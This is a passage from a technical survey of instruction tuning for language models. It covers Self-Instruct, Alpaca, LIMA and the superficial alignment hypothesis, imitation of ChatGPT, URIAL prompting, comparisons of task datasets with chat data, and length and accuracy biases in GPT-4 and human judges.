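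HelpSteer3 also includes professional annotators' written explanations of their judgement of each pair, which might help a reward model learn that caution suits medical questions better than some others. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) combines HelpSteer3 with other public datasets, including one of paired programs in which the rejected program contains a deliberately planted bug. These pairs have the same format as a labeller's choice between two stories, but the "preference" is based on correctness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists test sets whose labels come from a single person, a majority vote, a count of social media upvotes or a check of the right answer. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the labels record.

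Human judgements remain expensive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cost at $2 to $5 per comparison and suggests using another language model as a judge at a tenth of the price. It claims, without citing a source, that such judges agree with people 85% to 90% of the time. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* measured 68% agreement on the Arena comparisons. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only slightly more often, so 68% isn't necessarily a bad result, but it leaves plenty of room for systematic error. Collecting more labels from the same model would not remove the resulting bias, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as any difference between the probability that the judging model prefers a response and the probability that people do.

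Developers also filter the judgements they collect. The guide recommends three annotators per pair and discards pairs on which fewer than 70% of them agree. A two-to-one vote is 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* uses a large language model to evaluate every pair and discards those where the model's choice contradicts the dataset's label. Both filters remove careless mistakes, but they also remove pairs on which reasonable people disagree with each other or with the model. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs therefore learns from less disagreement than exists among users.

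## Imitation data, small datasets and what fine-tuning teaches

Few groups outside OpenAI could repeat InstructGPT's training, because OpenAI did not release its customers' prompts or its labellers' rankings, and new rankings are expensive to collect. From late 2022, open developers tried to train assistants with supervised fine-tuning alone, using responses from language models, volunteers or public websites. Raters liked the resulting models more than expected, and researchers began to argue about what fine-tuning teaches a model and how many examples it takes.

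### A model that writes its own training data

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write nearly all of its own training data. Yizhong Wang had also led the work on Super-NaturalInstructions, and the new method was an attempt to get beyond such collections, which mostly contain tasks that language researchers already study. It works as a loop:

1. The researchers and their lab colleagues write 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one solved example, and put them in a pool.
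2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, normally six by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 adds new ones in the same vein.
3. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction describes a classification task, using 31 labelled instructions as a guide.
4. GPT-3 writes an input and then an answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to fit it. In the usual order, a grammar-checking task produced mostly grammatical sentences, so almost every answer would have been the same.
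5. A filter drops instructions that overlap heavily with one already in the pool, or that mention things like images, which the model can't process. It also drops examples that give different answers to the same input. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. Not all were standard research tasks; one response is a pet's letter to an owner who pushes it away on the couch. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Wang, Kordi and colleagues argue that most of the faulty examples could still be useful for training because they were partly right or in the correct format.

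After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-3's zero-shot score on unseen Super-NaturalInstructions tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. The gain is less impressive than it looks. Untuned GPT-3 scored so low partly because it didn't stop writing after answering, and an untuned T5 model scored 25.7 on the same test. The InstructGPT model had learned from human demonstrations but not from rankings, so the result shows that generated examples can nearly replace demonstrations, but not whether they can replace preference training.

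The researchers also wrote 252 requests of the kind users might make, for example about emails or social media, and rated the answers themselves. The self-taught GPT-3 did far better on these than versions trained on T0's data or on Super-NaturalInstructions, and its share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points below that of the early InstructGPT. But the version trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored highest on that collection's own test, at 49.5, so each dataset worked best on the test that resembled it.

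### Learning from ChatGPT, or from people

When Wang, Kordi and colleagues replaced GPT-3's answers with those of text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, performance on the user requests improved by a further 10%. A Stanford group released Alpaca in 2023. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the group generated queries with Self-Instruct and also took the answers from text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained that model with human feedback, so Alpaca learned from human preferences indirectly.

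Vicuna's developers trained it to imitate ChatGPT, using conversations that people had shared online. They claimed that it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Other projects avoided copying a commercial model. Databricks employees wrote the 15,000 examples in the Dolly dataset. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), volunteers wrote both sides of conversations and ranked alternative replies. The aim was to open up research on every stage of InstructGPT's method, including the reward model.

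*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses existing web text as a source of human-written responses. A model tuned on a few examples writes an instruction that a web document could answer, and the same model then selects the best pairs for training. This is close to the input inversion that helped Flan 2022, except that the answers come from the open web instead of research datasets. After two rounds, the resulting LLaMA model outperformed all other LLaMA-based models on the Alpaca leaderboard that weren't trained on a stronger model's outputs.

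### A thousand careful examples

These datasets all contain thousands of examples. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

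LIMA's 1,000 training examples include 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions and 200 that the researchers wrote themselves. They wanted varied prompts but a uniform style of response. For Stack Exchange, they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and removed any in the first person. In their own answers, they often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen prompts asked for something harmful, and for these they wrote full or partial refusals that explained why.

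LIMA is the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on these examples. Crowdworkers compared its answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Bard, 46% with Claude and 43% with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so they preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time. LIMA also tended to beat a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

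LIMA's fine-tuning data contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. A version trained with 30 added dialogues failed on 1 of 46. Zhou, Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the ability was already present, since the model could hardly have learned to hold longer conversations from 30 dialogues alone.

The LIMA experiment shows that a strong pretrained model needs very little data to give answers that people often like. It gives weaker support to the claim that knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining. A thousand examples can't contain all the facts that LIMA used, so most of its knowledge must predate fine-tuning. But more fine-tuning might still add knowledge or capabilities, and a preference study is a poor way to test whether it does.

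The comparisons with other models are also hard to interpret. Text-davinci-003 had different pretraining, so its loss to LIMA doesn't show that human feedback is useless. Alpaca started from the same LLaMA model, but its training answers differed from LIMA's in source and style as well as number. The test prompts were also not very unusual, since 43 of the 50 that the researchers checked by hand resembled a training example in format. The researchers then added unfamiliar prompts to the other seven to make a set of 20. LIMA failed on 20% of these, compared with 12% of the original 50, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

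### Answers that look right

LIMA's results depend on raters being able to tell a good answer from one that only looks good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* with models trained to imitate ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT outputs from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

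The same training produced no such gain on benchmarks. The models did no better than the untuned LLaMA on MMLU's exam questions or on HumanEval, a programming test, and did worse on Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Models trained on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions did better. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on Natural Questions.

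| Training data | LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Natural Questions counts only exact matches as correct, so a chatty answer containing the right name could fail. Some of the losses and gains in the table may therefore come from how the answers were phrased. Phrasing wouldn't explain why broad imitation also failed to improve scores on the other two benchmarks.

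The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. When asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best imitation model copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong, which a crowdworker without expertise in the subject could easily miss.

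These findings undermine LIMA's evidence but not its hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues agree that capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning helps a model draw on what it learned there. In their experiments, using a larger base model improved both ratings and benchmark scores. They also warn that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining may teach it to guess. They object to treating raters' approval as a sign that the imitation model has caught up with ChatGPT.

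### Prompting instead of training

If fine-tuning mostly selects a style, a good prompt might have the same effect. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much tuning changes a model's word choice. They had Llama-2-chat, a version of Meta's Llama 2 tuned with human feedback, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the untuned model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had produced. That token was the untuned model's most probable one at 77.7% of positions and among its three most probable at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of the answer.

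A small number of changed tokens can still have a large effect. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the tuned model begins with "sorry", the untuned model will probably continue the refusal, and the two will be counted as agreeing at nearly every later position. Without that first word, the untuned model might have given the instructions. The measurement supports the claim that the two models share most of their knowledge, but not that they would behave similarly if each generated its own response.

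To test that, Lin and colleagues prompted untuned models with a description of a helpful assistant and three examples in a carefully chosen style, a method they call URIAL. In one example, a user asks about torturing a friend who stole money, and the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and ChatGPT scored safety.

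| Model | Untuned, with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples mattered a lot. With ordinary examples and no description of the assistant, the smallest model scored 3.18. On safety alone, URIAL raised its score from 1.97 to 4.29. Askell and colleagues had already used 14 fictional conversations to make a pretrained model act like an assistant, and URIAL needed about a thousand tokens.

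Lin and colleagues found that the open models, with or without tuning, were still weak at coding and mathematics. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, only Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, both from the original study, matched their official tuned versions. On the second turn, prompted models did much worse than tuned ones, perhaps because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. LIMA had a similar weakness before 30 dialogues were added to its training data, so the prompted models' apparent lack of conversational skill may be partly due to a lack of examples.

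### Skills that keep growing

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA and its successors had mostly tested chat, where a change of style can do much of the work. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that require several steps, and tested each model on the same kind of task. With *D* examples, accuracy *P* roughly followed a power law:

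P ∝ D^(1/b)

Doubling the data multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b). If *b* were 5, each doubling would raise accuracy by about 15%, for example from 40% to 46%. This relationship held over the range tested, but it can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The fit was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

They also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. The tasks included GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and SubQA, which contains multi-step questions.

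| Test and measure | LIMA's examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA, accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| SubQA, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o almost always preferred the model that was wrong far more often. On SubQA, it preferred the more accurate model. A win rate therefore isn't always misleading, but the accuracy figures were needed to tell the two cases apart.

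Analysing the wrong answers separates style from skill more directly. About 100 examples removed most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 mathematics examples. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, though they allow that the models may have been learning to apply reasoning they already had. They also trained and tested on the same kind of task, so their results show improvement with practice rather than the generalisation to unseen tasks that FLAN's developers wanted.

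### How much information fine-tuning adds

Part of this dispute comes from the hypothesis itself, which doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. Let *T* be a task, δ a target score and θ the parameters of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target with the model's help:

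C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a few changed parameters. All of these are measured in bits, so LIMA's small dataset and URIAL's short prompt can be compared on the same scale. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

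Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for the shortest ones they could find for mathematics, translation and instruction following. A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter is roughly 90,000 times as large.

This answers one of the objections from Raghavendra and colleagues. Scores can rise steadily with thousands of examples even if the total information added is tiny compared with what the model already contains. But the new definition drops the original claim about format, so a short program that teaches a model to do long division counts just as much as one that teaches it to be polite. The experiments also show that post-training has a large effect. Getting the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes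 to gigabytes, while post-trained models reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

### How many examples are enough

To match human preferences, a model has to learn an assistant's style, which is much the same whether the request is for a recipe or a story about a bear, so a few hundred good examples teach most of it. Generalising to unseen tasks depends on training on many kinds of task, and scores keep rising, though more and more slowly, as tasks are added. This would explain why 1,000 examples were enough for LIMA, while Flan 2022 used over 1,800 tasks.

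Experiments that varied the amount of data fit this account only in part.

| Study | What increased | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Kordi and colleagues | Generated instructions | Human ratings on user requests | Little gain after 16,000 |
| Wang, Kordi and colleagues | Generated instructions | Super-NaturalInstructions score | Little gain after some hundreds |
| Zhou, Liu and colleagues | Stack Exchange answers | Helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT | No gain from a 16-fold increase |
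| Gudibande and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations | Crowdworkers' preferences | Quick levelling off |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Examples of one kind of task | Accuracy on that kind of task | Continuing gains |

In Self-Instruct, ratings on user requests kept improving long after the score on unseen research tasks had stopped rising. User ratings should depend more on style, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if style takes fewer examples to learn. Wang, Kordi and colleagues suggest that more generated instructions didn't help on the research tasks because the two were too different. If so, additional examples help when they cover something that the test requires and the model hasn't yet practised.

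LIMA's other experiments also suggest that the number of examples alone is a poor guide to how useful a dataset is. ChatGPT gave better grades to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on 2,000 examples with varied questions from Stack Exchange than to one trained on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a how-to question. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality added half a point on a six-point scale. A small dataset for teaching style still has to be varied, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues admit that writing such examples takes a lot of effort.

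Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, drew 36 sets of 20,000 examples from a pool of 2 million, so the sets differed in content but not in size. They measured coverage by placing the instructions on a two-dimensional grid by meaning and counting the occupied squares. Their measure of depth combines the number of skills an example requires with how much easier its response becomes to predict after some fine-tuning. Coverage and depth together explained more than 70% of the variation in the loss on held-out instructions.

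That loss measures neither accuracy on unseen tasks nor human preference. Depth is partly based on loss, so some of the connection may come from how depth is defined. As LIMA trained, it got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, while ChatGPT gave LIMA's own answers higher grades. InstructGPT's developers had found a similar pattern with human ratings. A dataset chosen to lower the loss won't necessarily produce the assistant people like best.

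Loss and preference can also improve together. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, trained models to predict the instruction as well as the response. On LIMA's dataset, this raised the loss on the training responses but lowered it on responses from another dataset, a sign of less overfitting. It also improved win rates on AlpacaEval 1.0, where a language model compares the answers. The method helped most with few training examples or when long instructions came with short answers. Some of the apparent limits of small datasets may therefore come from how developers train on them.

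## Experiments that compare the two kinds of training

FLAN and InstructGPT each beat their base models, FLAN on research tasks and InstructGPT on customers' requests. To find out which kind of training data works better, researchers have to give both kinds of model the same test. A handful of studies did so in 2022 and 2023, and which kind did better depended heavily on the test.

### InstructGPT against FLAN and T0

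Ouyang and colleagues made their own versions of FLAN and T0 by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so that all the models they compared had the same pretraining. T0's dataset has 96 million examples and FLAN's has 1.2 million, so they used only about a million of T0's. They tried several training settings and used their reward model to score each model's answers to a set of prompts. For each dataset they kept the highest-scoring model, and both of these had trained on 896,000 examples. On FLAN's data the score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have helped.

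This selection method should have favoured the FLAN and T0 models, since the reward model predicts what labellers like. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time (both ±4 points). Ouyang and colleagues also compared each model with their supervised model, trained only on labellers' demonstrations.

| Model | How often labellers preferred it to the supervised model | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT to it |
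|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 26.8% | 79% |

The two columns measure different things, and one can't be calculated from the other. InstructGPT's odds against the supervised model are about 2.8 to 1, and the supervised model's odds against the FLAN model are about 2.4 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these odds multiply to about 6.5 to 1, so InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. It actually won 78% of the time. Either the labellers' preferences among the three models don't fit on a single scale, or the comparisons differed in some way, such as in their prompts.

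The supervised model's results are the most informative because it trained with the same loss as the FLAN and T0 models and never learned from rankings. Labellers still preferred its answers to theirs roughly seven times out of ten, although it trained on only about 13,000 prompts and each of the others had nearly 900,000 examples. Much of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from the content of the demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning.

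Ouyang and colleagues' first explanation is that research datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, so a model trained on FLAN has had little practice at anything like the bear story. Their second explanation is that research datasets can hardly match the variety of what real users type. They suggest that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both kinds of data.

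If the first explanation is right, the FLAN and T0 models should come closer to InstructGPT on classification and question answering, but the published win rates combine all prompts, so they can't show whether this happens. The test also favoured InstructGPT because its prompts, though written by new customers, came from the same service as most of InstructGPT's training prompts. In addition, the guidelines told labellers to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. For example, a bare "yes" to the museum question is correct, but few people would choose it over a "yes" with a reason.

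The experiment doesn't show which model would do better on unseen research tasks. The InstructGPT paper's table of benchmark scores doesn't include the FLAN and T0 models.

### Tk-Instruct against InstructGPT

Wang, Mishra and colleagues ran a similar test and got the opposite result. On their 119 unseen English tasks, Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 and InstructGPT 52.1, although InstructGPT had 16 times as many parameters. On 35 tasks in other languages, the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 13.3 points higher than InstructGPT.

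The researchers tested InstructGPT on only 20 items per task because of the cost, and they capped its answers at 128 tokens. They used text-davinci-001, a version available through OpenAI's API, which may differ from the model in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI had not released InstructGPT's training data, so the researchers also couldn't rule out that it included some of the test tasks, which would have helped the model.

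The scores are on ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. If this sequence has *c* words, then

P = c / (words in the answer), R = c / (words in the reference), ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

P falls when the answer contains extra words, and R falls when it leaves out words from the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

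One item in Super-NaturalInstructions states that a pair of lenses allows for "detailed observation of stars" and asks what the lenses allow for. The reference answer is the quoted phrase. The answers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Answer | c | P | R | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation of stars | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Detailed observation of cells | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
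| They let astronomers make a detailed observation of stars that look faint to the naked eye | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The long answer is correct and contains the whole reference, but it scores far below the wrong short answer about cells. Extra words lower the score even more when the reference is a single word. If the reference for the museum question is "yes", the answer "Yes, because the wing is part of the museum" scores 0.20.

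A model that tends to explain itself could lose many points this way. We don't know how many InstructGPT lost, though the two solved examples in each prompt would have shown it what form of answer to give. Wang, Mishra and colleagues also checked their results with crowdworkers, who compared models' answers with the references on 60 of the tasks. The workers judged Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference 77% of the time. Across the several models they rated, their verdicts correlated with the ROUGE-L scores at 0.998.

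That makes it unlikely that ROUGE-L badly distorted the ranking of those models on these tasks. Its scores for individual answers could still be unfair, because errors can cancel out in an average. Wang, Mishra and colleagues warn that the measure works poorly for tasks such as correcting errors, where a model can score well by copying the input. They also acknowledge that most of their tasks call for short answers, so the test gives little evidence of how well the models write stories or advice.

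Tk-Instruct had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on 757 other tasks from the same collection, with the same layout of definitions and examples. T0 had also trained on a task collection, but it scored 32.3, almost 20 points below InstructGPT, so this kind of training was not enough by itself to outscore InstructGPT. InstructGPT also scored 7.1 points higher than the original GPT-3, which suggests that training on what users want can help a model with unseen research tasks too.

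### Can task training replace human feedback?

Longpre and colleagues left human feedback out of their study of Flan 2022 partly because little of it was public, and the public data might suit only the model whose answers people had judged. They also argued that training on tasks alone can improve how people judge a model's open-ended answers. They expected the benefits of human feedback to add to those of task training, but considered it an open question how far developers could get without paying for demonstrations or ratings.

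Chung and colleagues compared Flan-PaLM, which was trained on tasks, with PaLM before instruction tuning, and reported that the tuning improved open-ended generation as well as benchmark results. Ouyang and colleagues had found something similar when labellers rated their FLAN and T0 models higher than plain GPT-3.

An untuned model is a weak baseline, however, because a tuned one could be rated higher simply for having learned to answer the question and stop. In Ouyang and colleagues' ratings, the FLAN and T0 models did only about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and worse than the supervised model.

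The results for Flan-PaLM and InstructGPT are therefore compatible. Training on tasks can improve a model's open-ended answers and still leave them worse than those of a model trained on demonstrations and rankings. The comparison with untuned PaLM doesn't show how PaLM would have done if trained on human feedback, or whether Flan 2022, which has many more tasks than the original FLAN and includes dialogue, would have narrowed the gap that Ouyang and colleagues measured.

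### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained the same model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, on each of 12 public datasets, so that differences between base models would not affect the comparison. They put every example into the same chat format and used only supervised fine-tuning, because few public resources for reinforcement learning existed. To test the models on open-ended requests, they used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003.

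The table gives results for some of the datasets. TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, each about a given passage. On HumanEval, the model had ten attempts at each programming problem.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan 2022 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
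| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Mixture of human-written data | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| The same mixture with data from GPT models | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

Flan 2022 produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest AlpacaEval win rate. ShareGPT came within 1.3 points of it on MMLU and had a 70.5% win rate on AlpacaEval. The extra tasks in Flan 2022 evidently didn't make it good training data for open-ended answers, at least in the sample of 100,000 examples the researchers used.

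None of these models was trained directly on preference comparisons. ShareGPT's answers reflect some of the human feedback used to train ChatGPT. But volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's answers, and a model trained on fewer than 35,000 of its examples still won 58.1% of the time. This agrees with the result for Ouyang and colleagues' supervised model. Training on requests like those of real users, paired with full answers, produces much of what raters like.

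Which kind of training data works better depends on the benchmark. Training on Flan 2022 lowered the HumanEval score from 28.6 to 16.8, while ShareGPT raised it to 34.1. On TyDiQA, both task collections raised the score, and ShareGPT lowered it by almost 13 points. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest that a model partly forgets skills that are rare in its fine-tuning data, such as reading other languages or reasoning in steps.

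They gave the name Tülu to models trained on the last mixture in the table. At 13 billion parameters, this mixture had the best average across the study's six tests, though it came first on only two. It also won fewer AlpacaEval comparisons than ShareGPT alone. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) later improved the mixture and added preference training with DPO, which the first study had left out.

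### Mixing tasks, chat and code

The Tülu mixtures combine datasets of very different sizes, so it is hard to tell what each dataset adds. In *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) took 20,000 examples each from P3 (research tasks), Alpaca (general requests) and CodeAlpaca (programming), and trained Llama 2 models on every combination. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 1,180 requests on eight qualities, including correctness and completeness. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

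| Training data | Average of six benchmarks | HumanEval, one attempt | Average GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 13.7 | – |
| P3 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 13.5 | 60.6 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 | 16.2 | 57.4 |
| P3 and Alpaca | 56.9 | 13.8 | 58.2 |
| P3 and CodeAlpaca | 57.9 | 16.8 | 54.2 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 56.1 | 17.5 | 61.2 |
| All three | 57.1 | 16.0 | 59.6 |

P3 gave the best results on the benchmarks and the worst on the open-ended requests. Adding it to Alpaca left the benchmark average almost unchanged and lowered the scores GPT-4 gave by 2.4 points. With the 13-billion-parameter model, the drop was 3 points, and P3's lead over Alpaca on the benchmarks was 0.2 points, down from 1.2 with the smaller model. When trained on P3 alone, the larger model solved only 0.3% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 15.4% for the untuned model.

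GPT-4's separate scores help explain why P3 did so badly on open-ended requests. The smaller model scored about the same for logical correctness with P3 as with Alpaca (47.2 and 47.6), but much lower for completeness (29.0 and 48.0). After training on P3, the model apparently reasoned about as well but answered too briefly. Surprisingly, GPT-4 also gave the P3 model a lower score for conciseness (68.6 compared with 81.6). GPT-4 may count omitting something important as a failure of conciseness, or a poor overall impression may have lowered all the scores.

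These experiments used two sizes of model, and most used equal amounts of each dataset, so they don't show that task data always harms a chat model. Wang, Wu and colleagues expect that larger models may be able to learn from more kinds of instruction without performing worse.

| Study | Training data | Test | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | FLAN, T0, or demonstrations and rankings | Customers' prompts, judged by labellers | Demonstrations and rankings |
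| Wang, Mishra and colleagues | Super-NaturalInstructions or InstructGPT's data | 119 unseen research tasks, scored with ROUGE-L | Super-NaturalInstructions |
| Chung and colleagues | Flan 2022 or none | Open-ended generation | Flan 2022 |
| Wang, Ivison and colleagues | 12 datasets and two mixtures | MMLU | Flan 2022 |
| Wang, Ivison and colleagues | The same | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | ShareGPT |
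| Wang, Wu and colleagues | P3, Alpaca, CodeAlpaca and their mixtures (7B model) | Six benchmarks | P3 |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | The same | Open-ended requests, scored by GPT-4 | Alpaca with CodeAlpaca |

Except for Flan-PaLM, which was compared only with an untuned model, the models that did better had mostly been trained on data that resembled the test in the kind of request and the form of the answer. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of which data suits which test than of which kind of training is better in general.

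### What judges reward

The results on open-ended requests also depend on which answers the judge favours. Among the 13-billion-parameter models in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, win rates judged by GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 simply counts tokens, and a longer answer to a request for career advice may well be more useful. The correlation doesn't show whether GPT-4 favours length itself or answers that are both long and good.

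The study used two Alpaca datasets with 52,002 examples each. Text-davinci-003 wrote the answers in the original, and GPT-4 wrote those in the newer version, which are about two and a half times as long. Training on the newer answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 21.9% to 63.1%, but the MMLU score only from 45.0 to 46.9. GPT-4 may have preferred the responses of the model trained on the newer data because they were better, because they were longer, or because they sounded like GPT-4.

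More test prompts don't remove a bias like this. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, chance would move the result by only about 1.7 points in a typical run, so the wordier model would appear to have a statistically solid lead. Wang, Ivison and colleagues randomised the order of the answers to guard against a preference for whichever comes first. Length bias has no such simple remedy, because length is part of the answer.

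Human judges have their own biases, and what they are asked to judge can change the result. In the Tülu study, eighteen researchers and students compared answers and also marked whether each was acceptable on its own, that is, whether it did what the user asked without significant errors or repetition. Judged by GPT-4, Tülu with 7 billion parameters had a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the human-written mixture (43.4%). But the human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often, so a model can win many comparisons with impressive answers and still make more mistakes.

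Guidelines for labellers can counteract some of their biases. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers that a helpful answer is not overly long or rambling, so length probably helped InstructGPT less than it would have without that instruction. But labellers also need knowledge that guidelines can't supply, and Gudibande and colleagues' crowdworkers approved of imitation models whose confident answers were often wrong. An automated judge can make the same mistake. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judged answers to school mathematics problems and preferred those of the less accurate model.

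Researchers were still using both automated and human judges in 2025 and 2026. Shi reported win rates from AlpacaEval, which uses an automated judge, while Arena collected votes from its visitors. Arena's voters know what they wanted from their own prompts but may be unable to check the facts. An automated judge agreed with them on only 68% of comparisons, so the two methods could easily rank closely matched models differently.

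The comparisons between task collections and other training data are older than these uses of judges. Their newest base model is Llama 2, from 2023, so we can't infer from them how much the choice of instruction data would matter for a model pretrained in 2026.

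## What training for one aim costs the other

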